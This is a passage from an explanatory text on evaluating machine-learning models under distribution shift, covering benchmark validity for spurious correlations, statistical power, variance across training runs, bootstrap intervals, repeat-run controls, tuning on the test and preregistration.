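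- Ordinary training must fail. A model trained in the usual way should do clearly worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- The benchmark must have discriminative power, meaning that different methods get different scores. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- The benchmark must have convergent validity, one sign of construct validity. It should agree with benchmarks that measure similar things and disagree more with those that don't.

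### Measuring how much the shortcut matters

To apply the third requirement, we first need to know which benchmarks are similar. Bell and colleagues argue that three things determine how a benchmark of this kind behaves: how often the spurious feature goes with the answer, how easily a model can learn the spurious feature, and how hard the real task is. A simple measure of association covers only the first. For example, if colour predicts the digit but the model receives only greyscale images, the association is strong but the model can't use it.

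They therefore train the same network twice. One copy gets ordinary training. For the other, they give each example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, so that rare combinations such as water birds over land count as much as common ones. Then they compare the two on the worst group of the test:

*K* = log [*P*(correct labels | images, reweighted model) / *P*(correct labels | images, ordinary model)].

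A high *K* means the spurious correlation causes much of the task's difficulty. For example, if the ordinary model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 on each picture in the worst group, and the reweighted model gives it 0.7, the natural logarithm of the ratio is log(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 per picture. A *K* near zero means penalising the shortcut made little difference, and a negative *K* means the reweighted model did worse.

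Bell and colleagues checked *K* by altering benchmarks in ways that should change it. *K* rose when they strengthened the link between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds, and when they made the birds harder to see. It fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. But it became less reliable when they added mistakes to the background labels, since both the groups and the weights depend on those labels.

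They also built two benchmarks whose results they could predict, much like reference agents. Citybirds, a positive control, is a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, so it should be as valid as the original. Animals vs. Plants, a negative control, groups pictures by whether they come from Asia or Europe. A simple classifier couldn't identify the continent from the picture, so models have no practical shortcut.

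| Benchmark | *K* | Spread across groups, ordinary training | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
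| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |

The two spreads are in percentage points. The last column shows how quickly a benchmark's agreement with other benchmarks declines as the difference between their *K* values grows. For Waterbirds, the correlation with another benchmark falls by about 0.41 for each unit of difference in *K*.

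ImageNetBG fails all three requirements. Bell and colleagues judge that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants meet the first two but not the third. MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, was not designed to test for spurious features, so its failure here is not a criticism of the original dataset.

The two controls support the method as a whole, since Citybirds matches Waterbirds and Animals vs. Plants ultimately fails. But Animals vs. Plants passes the first requirement even though it has no usable shortcut. Some groups of pictures are harder than others, so a gap between groups isn't enough to show that a benchmark measures reliance on a spurious feature.

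The verdicts also involve some judgement, because no fixed threshold separates a pass from a failure. Animals vs. Plants and MetaShift have almost the same spread across methods, only slightly above ImageNetBG's. Bell and colleagues say that *K* values for image models and text models aren't comparable. This weakens the verdict on MultiNLI, because most of the benchmarks they compare it with consist of images.

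### When every method gets the same score

Bell and colleagues point out in a footnote that a valid benchmark could have low discriminative power because none of the methods works, so all of them score similarly. They don't expect this to matter in practice, since ordinary training is one of the methods they compare and should already have failed. But if the other methods fail too, the scores will still be close together. A better reason for their view is that they found no benchmark where ordinary training failed badly and all methods scored about the same.

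A model that can't use the shortcut would settle the question in a particular case. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) includes such a model for a version of ColoredMNIST, a network that is given the digits only in grey. With 500 training examples, it scored 82% under the shift, compared with 69% for ordinary training and 72% for IRM. Ordinary training and IRM differ by only 3 points, but the grey network's score shows that a better method could score much higher on this test.

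With 2,000 training examples, the scores were 93%, 90% and 91%. The gap between the grey network and ordinary training shrank from 13 points to 3, so how well this test separates the two depends on the amount of training data. An evaluator who reports that a benchmark separates sound models from flawed ones should say how the models were trained.

For a policy, the counterpart would be an agent that can't see the sign at the junction. If this agent scores no higher than the others when the sign is misleading, the test may be too hard for every agent, or the other agents may not be using the sign. If it scores much higher, the other agents' similar scores mean that they share the flaw of relying on the sign.

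### Agreement with real use

Benchmark scores help someone choose a system if they predict how well it will do in that person's own setting. Bell and colleagues tested three ways of using benchmarks to choose a method for a new dataset: take the method with the best average over all benchmarks, the one with the best average over the valid benchmarks, or the winner on the valid benchmark whose *K* is closest to the new dataset's. They treated each benchmark in turn as the new dataset, then added Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world.

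Excluding invalid benchmarks before averaging gave a better result on six of nine datasets. Choosing by the closest benchmark gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of eight. The gains were small. Compared with averaging over everything, choosing by the closest benchmark raised worst-group accuracy by about 0.35 percentage points on average, but lowered it by 3.6 points on MetaShift. On Dollar Street, the three strategies scored 58.65%, 58.81% and 59.25%.

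Dollar Street also has a low *K*, so spurious correlation probably isn't the main reason models do badly on it. A method that avoids shortcuts very well might therefore do little to improve their performance there. The benchmark may correctly measure the failure it targets while the system's users mostly suffer from a different one.

Some algorithms estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data from signs such as its confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested such algorithms and found that they fail on datasets whose groups come from a strong spurious correlation. When the groups were the categories of PACS, which involved no such correlation, five algorithms ranked models reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. The failures are a problem for evaluators because a model that takes a shortcut can be confident and wrong, which is when they would most like a warning.

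For robots, an evaluator can run the same policies in a simulator and on real machines, then compare the success rates. A high correlation is encouraging but can hide serious mistakes, as in this hypothetical example:

| Policy | Success in the simulator | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% |
| B | 20% | 15% |
| C | 30% | 20% |
| D | 70% | 60% |
| E | 75% | 50% |
| F | 80% | 45% |

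The correlation over all six policies is 0.95, but the simulator reverses the order of the three best. Choosing policy F for its simulated score would give a real success rate 15 percentage points lower than choosing policy D. The high correlation comes mostly from the gap between the weak policies and the strong ones, as with the digit models. An evaluator who wants to choose among good policies should also report the correlation among those policies and how much real success would be lost by trusting the simulator.

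A shift test needs a further comparison, because a simulator can predict overall success and still be wrong about a particular failure. If the test swaps the positions of two objects to catch policies that repeat memorised movements, the evaluator should make the same swap on the real table and measure how much each policy's success rate falls. Suppose 10 of 20 policies repeat memorised movements on the real robot, and the simulated test flagged 8 of those and 3 of the other 10. With the real robot as the reference standard, the test's sensitivity is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 30%, and neither figure can be calculated from the correlation between overall success rates.

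## Sampling error and tuning on the test

The robot example uses only ten flawed and ten sound policies. Flagging 8 of the 10 flawed policies is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 49% to 94%, so even a well-designed test can give the wrong result by chance. The result can also be wrong if developers tuned their systems to the test.

### How many levels a comparison needs

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of familiar levels and 50% of shifted ones. The evaluator wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting this drop, with a test that would report a difference only 5% of the time if there were none. The number of independent levels needed in each condition is

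*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for a two-sided 5% level and 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.5, this is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385. A drop from 60% to 55% would take about 1,530.

With 100 levels per condition, the difference has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and the test has only about a 30% chance of detecting the drop. Evaluators who detect it will overestimate its size, because an observed difference has to exceed 13.7 points to be significant.

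Testing each level in both a familiar and a shifted version can reduce the number of levels needed. If the agent solves 15% of levels only in the familiar version and 5% only in the shifted one, about 150 pairs are enough to detect the 10-point drop in its success rate.

Robot experiments are often much smaller. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes a Toyota Research Institute team that ran 50 trials per task and condition on real robots and 200 in simulation. The team warned that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power". Even 200 trials would give only a 52% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 60% to 50% on a single task, and 50 trials would give only a 17% chance.

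### Episodes, levels and training runs

Running each level several times provides less information than running more levels, because an agent that fails a maze once will probably fail it again. If the correlation between two episodes on the same level is *ρ*, then *N* episodes on each level provide only as much information as *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.5, 400 episodes spread evenly over 40 levels are equivalent to about 73 independent episodes. If both the agent and the environment are deterministic, they are equivalent to 40.

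What counts as one sample depends on the claim. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that for a claim about unfamiliar objects, the sample size is the number of objects. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, doesn't reset the scene between jobs, so one job can affect the next. It therefore calls for treating the whole run as one sample, or at least accounting for the dependence between jobs.

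Claims about a training method add another layer, because training the same network again with a different random seed gives a different policy. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives the variance of an average score when there are *m* training runs, *K* levels for each run and *N* episodes on each level:

variance = σ²(run)/*m* + σ²(level)/(*mK*) + σ²(episode)/(*mKN*).

Suppose the three variances are 0.01, 0.08 and 0.16. They add up to 0.25, the variance of a single pass or fail when the success rate is 50%. Here are three ways to spend 1,000 episodes:

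| Training runs | Levels per run | Episodes per level | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10.5 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 10.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 3.5 points |

Treating all 1,000 episodes as independent would give a standard error of 1.6 points in every row. The formula assumes that each run gets its own levels. If all ten runs share the same 100 levels, the level term doesn't shrink with the number of runs, and the standard error in the last row rises to 4.4 points.

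For a claim about one finished policy, such as the one a company will release, the run term drops out. The standard errors in the first two rows are then 3.1 and 1.5 points, so using more levels does reduce the error.

### When training runs disagree

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar data, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on shifted examples where subject and object swap places, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

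In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce models that do equally well on familiar data but behave differently on other data. Scores on familiar data can't distinguish these models, and a shift test on one of them provides little information about the others.

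Robot policies can vary in the same way. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained four kinds of policy to put a green ball in a basket, then tested them in light about half as bright as in training. Four runs of one policy, SmolVLA, trained on the same 50 demonstrations, succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of ten episodes. In the four runs trained on 200 demonstrations, the arm never started moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of ten episodes. The demonstrations began with a few seconds of stillness, and some runs seem to have learned this pause more thoroughly than others. Cowling found no clear difference between runs for two other policies, ACT and π0.5, but ten episodes per test were enough to detect only a large difference.

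*RE-0* (2026) trained models to write programs that control a robot. On one task, training seemed to raise success from 34 out of 50 to 50 out of 50. The trained model then succeeded in 49 of 50 new starting situations, so the result didn't depend on the situations in the test. But two more training runs on the same data got only 33 out of 50 each. The first model was better at this task, but the training method didn't reliably produce such models.

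Results don't always differ much between runs. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) trained robot policies with four image encoders, three times each. The average success rate over twelve tasks had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 1.7 points across runs, and the encoders ranked in the same order every time. An average over many tasks may vary less than the rate of one particular failure, so an evaluator should measure the variation in the score their claim depends on.

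### Resampling runs and levels

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data, with replacement, and seeing how much the result varies. For a shift test where every run faces the same levels, the procedure is:

1. Make a table with a row for each training run and a column for each level. Each cell holds the results on the familiar and shifted versions of the level.
2. Draw as many rows as there are runs, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
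3. Draw as many columns as there are levels in the same way, using the same columns for every row.
4. If the cells contain several episodes, redraw those too.
5. Calculate the average drop from familiar to shifted versions.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

If each run has its own levels, the evaluator draws levels separately within each run in step 3. For a claim about one finished policy, the evaluator skips step 2.

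D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, used simulations to measure how leaving out a layer of sampling affects confidence intervals. Their benchmark, DigiWorld, tests agents that operate phone apps. It contains many task templates, each with configurations that vary the data, colours and starting screen. When they redrew only the repeated attempts, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 17% of the time. This rose to 56% when they also redrew the configurations, and to 95% when they redrew the templates too. They evaluated finished commercial models, so they had no training runs to redraw.

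Resampling can't make up for having very few runs. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), which redraws runs and then test items within them, warns that its intervals are only approximate with three runs. Three runs allow only ten different selections in step 2, and the bootstrap understates the standard deviation between runs by about 18% on average, even when the runs are typical. Five runs that all favour the same method still don't reach the 5% level in a two-sided sign test, because five fair coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16, or about 6% of the time.

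*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained each method 20 times. On average, the interval around the mean score extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20 only because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

Five runs can be enough to detect a large effect. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) tested a network with a built-in symmetry against an ordinary one on a pushing task. In unseen conditions, the symmetric network's error barely changed, while the ordinary network's grew by 9.6 degrees on average over five runs, with a reported interval of 6.1 to 13.1. Recalculating the interval with Student's *t* distribution, which allows for the small number of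 runs, widens it to about 4.6 to 14.6, still well above zero.

### The repeat-run control

If results vary this much without a shift, an evaluator needs to know how much of an observed change the shift caused. The repeat-run control reruns the measurement, changing only the random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares this to measuring one object twice to learn the precision of a ruler. In its experiments, variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error from the choice of test questions.

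In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) applied the control to programs that judge whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. They altered the reasoning in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as rewording or translating it, and counted how often the verdict changed. They also trained each program four times and counted how often the verdict on the same unaltered text differed between runs. They subtracted the second figure from the first and attributed the remainder to the shift.

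| Program | All verdict changes | Changes between runs, unaltered text | Share attributed to randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biasing features | 31.0% | 9.3% | 30% |
| Counterfactual | 28.0% | 8.4% | 30% |
| Hidden state | 25.0% | 7.5% | 30% |
| Instance level | 27.0% | 8.1% | 30% |
| Attribution consistency | 28.2% | 23.2% | 82% |
| SIFT, their own | 10.2% | 2.8% | 27% |

Mohammad and colleagues conclude that randomness accounts for over 80% of the instability, but their figures support this for only one of the six programs. For the other five, the shift accounts for 70% or more.

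Even the 82% is doubtful. Averaging the four runs should greatly reduce changes that come from randomness, so it should have helped attribution consistency far more than the other programs. But it reduced attribution consistency's verdict changes by about 15%, the same as for the three other existing programs that Mohammad and colleagues averaged. The subtraction also assumes that randomness and the shift almost never flip the same verdict. They report that this is true, which is surprising because either should easily flip a borderline case.

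The control is still a good one, but it has to repeat whatever differs between the two measurements. If the evaluator runs one frozen policy on familiar and shifted levels, the control should run that policy twice on the familiar levels, not retrain it. Cowling did something similar with twelve pairs of tests, using the same trained policy and the same ten ball positions for both tests in a pair. The outcome changed at 40 of the 120 positions. Someone who had altered the scene between the two tests might have attributed those changes to the alteration.

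### How tuning undoes a test

Developers usually make many choices when training a system, such as how long to train and which saved version to keep. If they base these choices on results from the shifted test, the system's score on that test is no longer a fair estimate of its performance under the shift.

Part of the problem is luck. Suppose 20 saved versions of a policy all have a true success rate of 50%, and each faces 100 levels. If their results are independent, the best will score about 59% on average. On new levels, it will average 50%.

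Even on new levels, the choices can fit the system to the particular kind of shift. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes how this happened with VQA-CP, a benchmark where a model answers questions about pictures. Its makers divided an older collection, VQA v2, so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. If "yes" is usually right for a certain type in training, "no" is usually right in the test. A model that guesses from the question alone should therefore do badly.

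The paper found three practices that defeated this purpose:

- Most methods exploited knowledge of how the makers had divided the questions, for example by steering the model away from the answers that were common in training.
- Many researchers chose settings on the shifted test itself, because the benchmark had no official validation set.
- To show that a method still worked on familiar data, most researchers retrained the model on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced. The familiar score and the shifted score therefore came from two different models.

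To show how much this could raise scores, the paper tested a program that ignores the picture and guesses at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It scored 83% on yes/no questions and 49% on counting questions, higher than any published method in the comparison.

The paper also reports results for a simple training penalty, applied when the model gives the correct answer despite being shown the wrong picture. The table compares two strengths of the penalty with ordinary training. "Other" questions have many possible answers, so the correct one is hard to guess.

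| Method | Shifted test, all | Shifted, yes/no | Shifted, other | Familiar, same model | Familiar, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.8% | 43.0% | 44.0% | 64.7% | 59.9% |
| Penalty of strength 5 | 51.2% | 75.1% | 46.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| Penalty of strength 12 | 55.4% | 83.9% | 44.2% | 54.2% | 57.2% |
| Guessing rare answers | 31.8% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 24.4% | 27.5% |

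Anyone choosing by the overall shifted score would pick strength 12, although on the "other" questions it scores barely higher than ordinary training. At that strength the model loses 10.5 points on familiar questions, but the retrained copy loses only 2.7, so the usual check would have missed most of the drop.

A policy could pass a shift test in the same way. In the test with reversed signs at a junction, an agent that always turns the opposite way from the sign would score 90% without looking for the exit. Developers could produce such an agent unintentionally by keeping whichever version did best on the reversed levels.

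### Choosing settings without the test

Developers still have to choose settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method for coping with shift is incomplete until it specifies how to choose them, and built three selection criteria into DomainBed. They said earlier results were hard to compare partly because settings had been selected inconsistently, a problem their own comparison avoided.

Choosing settings by their score on familiar data avoids tuning on the test, but it may favour shortcuts, which often raise that score. Developers can do better by choosing settings on one shifted set and keeping another unused until the final report. If the training data come from several environments, developers can also leave each one out of training in turn and choose the settings that do best on the environments left out.

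The two shifted sets should differ in how the sign relates to the exit, not only in their individual levels. If both reverse the sign, the agent that turns away from it passes both. The final set should therefore include some levels where the sign is unrelated to the exit, since this agent would be right only half the time there. Reporting the same trained agent's score on familiar levels would also expose the problem, because it would be right only 10% of the time on those.

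In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), robot policies that differed only in their random seed transferred to a real robot with varying success. Some had learned to drop a peg above its hole and grasp it again, which worked in simulation but needed precise timing. The researchers therefore chose the policy that did best in simulation when they added noise to its actions, and found that performance under this noise predicted real performance well. Because they made the choice in simulation, the real robot remained available as a separate test.

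### Hidden levels

D'Oro and colleagues show that a fixed, public set of levels can fail badly as a test. They recorded successful attempts by a leading model on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks that always start the same way, and wrote a script that repeats the recorded clicks without looking at the screen. The script succeeded in 71.1% of tasks, compared with 70.6% for the model.

In a deterministic environment, the script's expected success rate on a task is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the model's success rate and *k* is the number of attempts the script could copy from. With *p* = 30% and *k* = 5, this is 83%. On DigiWorld, where the data, colours and starting screen vary, the script's score fell to 6.9%, while the model scored 45.7%.

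Keeping the final levels hidden prevents this kind of copying and keeps them out of future training data. But developers learn a little about the levels from every score they receive, so those who can submit hundreds of versions can still tune to them. The evaluator can limit submissions or generate new levels each time. If it generates new levels, it can run the same reference agents on the old and new sets to check that the difficulty hasn't changed.

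### Fixing the analysis in advance

Evaluators can also tune the analysis, often without noticing. They may exclude a few levels that seem unfair, or switch to a score that shows a clearer drop. Before the first run, they should write down the target failure, the main score, the numbers of runs and levels, which levels they will exclude, and what result counts as a failure.

*SIFT* shows why a preregistered plan has to be exact. Mohammad and colleagues registered five predictions and report that three failed. One of the predictions was that verdicts would change at least 25% of the time. The paper describes this prediction in two ways, one counting all changes and the other counting only those attributed to the shift. Five of the six programs reach 25% on the first count, and none do on the second.

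The plan should also state how many comparisons the evaluator will make. Cowling ran 20 tests for differences between training runs. One, for ACT, gave a p-value of 0.049, which he discounted because chance alone would likely produce about one such result in 20 tests.

Finally, the plan needs a rule for when to stop testing. An evaluator who checks for significance after each fifth of the data and stops as soon as a result is significant raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. Sequential tests, such as those in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), set stricter thresholds to allow for repeated checks, so an evaluator can stop early when the difference between two robot policies is large.
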